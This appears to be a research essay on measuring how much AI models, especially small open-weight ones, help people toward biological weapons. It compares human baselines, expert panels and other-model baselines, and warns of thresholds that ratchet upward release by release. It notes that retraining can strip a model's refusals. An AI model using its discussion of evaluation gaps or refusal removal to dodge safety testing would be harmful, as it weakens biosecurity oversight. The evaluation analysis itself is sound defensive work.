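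Righetti defines the coaching threshold partly as a trial result showing that AI enables another 10% of people with science or technology degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. The laboratory trial found no sign of such an effect. Its participants were mostly students in those fields, the virus was simpler than influenza, and the rough confidence interval excludes a benefit of 10 percentage points.

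### How the choice of user changes the baseline

If the concern is novices, the internet-only baseline still applies, but only a trial can show whether they can follow a model's advice.

A model can help trained people even if it scores lower than they do, so outscoring them is the wrong test of whether it would help. Suppose a virologist answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a small model answers 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model will be right on about 18 of the 60 questions that the virologist misses. A virologist who could always recognise a correct answer would reach about 58 with the model's help. Without that ability, the virologist would gain little and might do worse.

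A rule that allows the release of any model that scores below experts therefore does little to address the danger that the model could help an expert. Evaluators could get a first estimate of that danger by reporting the model's score on the questions that experts got wrong, which would require results for each question. A stronger test would have each expert do similar tasks with and without the model, in varying order. Comparing experts with themselves helps because they differ from one another much more than novices do.

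Such trials are hard to run. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and the work needs stricter oversight. It recommends piloting designs now. The need for these trials is growing because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training. In a September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the company's assessment now depends on how much the model helps expert researchers, and urges the company to run more tests with human participants.

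### What a small model changes

Hong and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic all tested closed models from leading developers. Reflection ran an uplift trial on Beam, an open-weight model, but it is far too large to run on modest hardware. Evidence about small models is therefore mostly indirect.

A small model's mistakes matter more in a long procedure than on a test. In a task with 18 critical steps, advice that is right 95% of the time on each step gives about a 40% chance of getting every step right. At 85%, the chance falls to about 5%. A trained user who caught half of the mistakes would raise it to about 25%, while it would stay at about 5% for a novice who caught none.

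Small models are probably also worse at talking with a novice, who describes problems vaguely. If leading models of mid-2025 struggled with poor questions, small ones probably struggle more. They are weaker with images too. *BenchBench-Protocol* found that open models trailed the leading closed ones on staining and imaging tasks.

The laboratory trial gives a rough upper limit on how much some small models would help novices. Participants in the model group could use o3, which scored 43.8% on VCT, but they finished no more often than the internet group. Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, scored only 23.8% on the text-only questions, so it is unlikely to help novices more than o3 did. This limit will no longer apply once small models match the leading models of 2025.

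Private use and free modification have the opposite effect. Private use lets a person ask the same question a thousand times, although that helps only someone who can pick out the right answer. The participants in the laboratory trial did not face safety classifiers either, so the lack of them is less of a difference than it might seem. Modification matters more, because an owner could connect the model to laboratory software or retrain it on biology. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for models with such additions.

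Open weights also make trials harder to time. METR proposes using quick tests for each new model and running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the tests can be trusted. If a trial found a serious benefit to attackers, a company could tighten the safeguards on models it had already released. METR says this reasoning does not hold for releases that cannot be rolled back. For a small open-weight model, the trial would have to come before the release, and participants would have to use a copy that someone had already tried to improve.

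## Other models as the comparison

A developer that cannot afford a human trial, or even a small expert panel, can still run another company's model on the same questions. This takes far less time than recruiting people and avoids many of the problems with human baselines. Both models can answer every question in the same format and be marked the same way, and there is no risk of human participants secretly using a chatbot.

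Expert scores are also becoming less useful for telling strong models apart. All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* outscored the experts on HPCT, so the expert score doesn't distinguish among them. Donoughe argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a farewell post as head of SecureBio's AI group, that because experts write the questions and check the answers, nobody can supply a reliable answer key for harder questions once models outperform the best scientists. Donoughe suggests tasks such as predicting the results of new experiments, where the predictions can be checked against the results. Evaluators could still use such tests to compare two models when both outperform people.

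The most important reason to compare a new model with other models is that the public already has capable open-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds beyond existing alternatives. If a new model adds nothing to what people can already download, withholding it protects almost nobody. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new open models with both existing tools and closed models, and says that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

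Closed models are a poor baseline for judging what an open-weight release adds. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The release could still have added risk, because OpenAI could monitor and block users of the closed model. Better evidence that it added little was that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, performed about as well. Anterola and colleagues include the difference between open and closed models in their risk model by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's servers and can be higher for open weights.

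### Reflection's assessment of Beam

Reflection's report on Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, gives an unusually full example of using other models as the comparison. Reflection's safety policy gives a "Limited" rating to models that neither shift the balance between attack and defence nor expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Because the policy defines this rating relative to other models, Beam could outscore experts by any margin and still receive it.

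| Test | Experts | Beam | Best other open-weight model | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | Joint third |
| HPCT | 31% | 61% | 60.7% | First |
| MBCT | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | Eighth |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | Eighth |

Beam scored between one and a half and three times as high as the experts, but it looks ordinary next to the other models. Each model attempted the 100 HPCT questions three times, and Beam came first by only one correct answer out of 300. It came eleventh on both of the ABC-Bench tasks that Reflection ran. The company concluded that Beam's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That seems a fair description of how much knowledge Beam adds.

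For chemistry, Reflection compared Beam only with random guessing and the other open models. It described Beam's 62.4% on WMDP as "limited" capability because the other models scored as high as 78.2%. But the experts in Shanghai AI Lab's comparison scored 43.3% on WMDP chemistry, 19 points below Beam.

Reflection also ran an uplift trial in biology, with another model as the comparison. It recruited people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education, and analysed results from 20 of them. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Participants didn't know which model they had. Each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a virus from a past pandemic, using only the assigned model. A specialist marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the final score. The rest depended on how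 far the plan got through the required sequence of stages.

| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

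The many zeros are some evidence for that conclusion, at least for people with no scientific training and only five hours. But the trial had no group without AI, so it could only compare the two models with each other. We can't tell how much Kimi K3 helped the person who scored 56, who might have done nearly as well with a search engine. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional successes with Beam. If a quarter of such users could write a good plan with its help, a group of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

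Refusals may have contributed to Beam's lower mean. On SecureBio's refusal test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the version in the trial behaved similarly, some of Beam's apparent safety advantage would disappear once an owner retrained it to comply. A fairer comparison would use copies of both models that no longer refuse.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a comparison with other models. Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company calls showing that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, how easily it can be customised or its accessibility could make harmful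 abilities easier to use.

Accessibility matters especially for small models. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model matched Beam's 52% on VCT. The public would already have a model with that score, but many more people could run the small one privately. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the small model's weights take up about 15 gigabytes and Beam's about 250. A developer should therefore compare the small model first with other models that run on similar hardware.

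### What STREAM asks when there is no human baseline

McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out a human baseline if they explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. One acceptable reason is that testing people is infeasible because of cost, law or safety. In their example, export-control rules would require official approval for each technical area, which would take six to twelve months. Another acceptable reason is that human scores would be uninformative, perhaps because weaker models already score far above experts. For full credit, developers must support the reason with details, such as a rough cost.

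The second reason applies better to leading models than to small ones. Code World Model scored almost the same as experts on VCT, so the expert score is still informative for models like it.

A developer whose model is not among the most capable can meet the minimum requirement by comparing it with a higher-scoring leading model. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the comparison is useful and what makes it uncertain. A lower score than a leading model's is reassuring only if someone has established that the leading model is acceptably safe, or that the public can already use it without effective safeguards.

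Developers can also ask experts what score would worry them. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical panel of four senior academics, two people with experience in biodefence and two specialists in testing AI models. The panel uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's responses. After three rounds, the panel agrees that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and might call for closer monitoring, while a higher score is highly concerning and could justify stronger safeguards.

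Such a panel is most useful if it sets its thresholds before anyone sees the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this order for thresholds in general, and ask developers to disclose whether they followed it. Otherwise, a developer whose model scored 63% could find reasons to set the threshold at 65%.

A panel can still choose a poor threshold. Donoughe reports that scientists generally overestimate their own abilities and how much they agree with one another. If panel members assumed that a good virologist would score 60% on VCT, when specialists average about 22%, they would probably set the threshold much too high. Showing them existing human scores first would help, as would asking separately about novices and trained users.

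### How small steps add up

McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each release helps justify the next and increasingly capable comparison models hide a worrying absolute level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" scenario.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 15% on VCT, and developers agree to release only models that score no more than eight points above the best one already available. Three developers then publish models in turn:

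| Release | Score | Lead over the previous best | Lead over the original 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Second | 29% | 7 points | 14 points |
| Third | 36% | 7 points | 21 points |

Every release complies with the rule, but the best open model's score has risen from well below the expert average of about 22% to well above it. A rule that capped scores at 25%, ten percentage points above the original 15%, would have blocked the second release.

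Measurement error makes the steps even easier to overlook. On the 101 text-only questions, the margin of error on a seven-point difference is roughly 11 points. Each developer could truthfully report that its model was not significantly better than the last, even though the total rise of 21 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Real releases already form a chain of this kind, though the steps may be smaller. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with earlier open models, and Thinking Machines did the same for Inkling. Reflection then compared Beam with models including gpt-oss-120b and Inkling. The next developer can point to Beam's 61% on HPCT. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises one developer's release assessment for resting on "a moving target" and lacking external oversight.

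Defenders of marginal comparisons reply that a developer is responsible only for the risk its own release adds. If the third developer in the example had withheld its model, the public would still have had the model that scored 29%. The reply is stronger when an equally capable and accessible model is already available, because withholding another gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm.

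But the reply does not settle how much total risk is acceptable. It also understates each developer's contribution, since each release adds its own seven points and raises the baseline for the next developer. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk, then judge marginal risk against it. The limit need not be a fixed test score, because better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve.

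Once one developer has crossed a fixed limit, enforcing it against everyone else may block useful models without making anyone much safer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this by letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is hard to apply to open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

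Shared limits would reduce the pressure on companies to match the least careful one. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could check, but found too little evidence to set one for biology. Until someone can set one, a human baseline at least gives developers a reference point that does not rise with every model release.

### AI tools as part of the status quo

In its early trial of GPT-4, OpenAI could reasonably treat the internet as the existing resource. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so "internet only" is an artificial condition that evaluators must enforce.

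A developer that wants to know what a new release would add should let the comparison group use the AI tools people already have. But those tools may help an attacker less than they help a test-taker, because a search engine or commercial chatbot might answer a harmless proxy question but refuse the dangerous question it stands in for. For hazardous subjects, the most relevant existing tool may be an open-weight model that someone has retrained not to refuse.

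A baseline from before these tools answers a different question, which is how much help AI has added altogether. Suppose novices would score 5% on a test with the tools of 2021, 25% with the AI tools now in common use, and 30% with a new model:

30 − 5 = (25 − 5) + (30 − 25)

The new model adds five points to what novices can do today, but AI as a whole has added 25. If evaluators updated the baseline every year and reported only the latest gain, they could keep finding small effects while novices became steadily more capable. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem, and Anterola and colleagues also set their biological baseline before generative AI.

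Both comparisons are useful for a release decision. The gain since 2021 helps show whether novices with AI have become dangerous, and the gain over current tools helps show how much withholding this particular model would achieve. A new model could add nothing to current tools and still belong to a group of models that together had made novices far more capable.

The baseline of novices working without AI will become harder to measure. Evaluators can bar participants from using AI, but they can't easily remove AI-written pages from the web or undo what participants have already learned from chatbots. Scores from earlier novices will therefore become more useful, provided evaluators keep the original questions private and reuse them unchanged.
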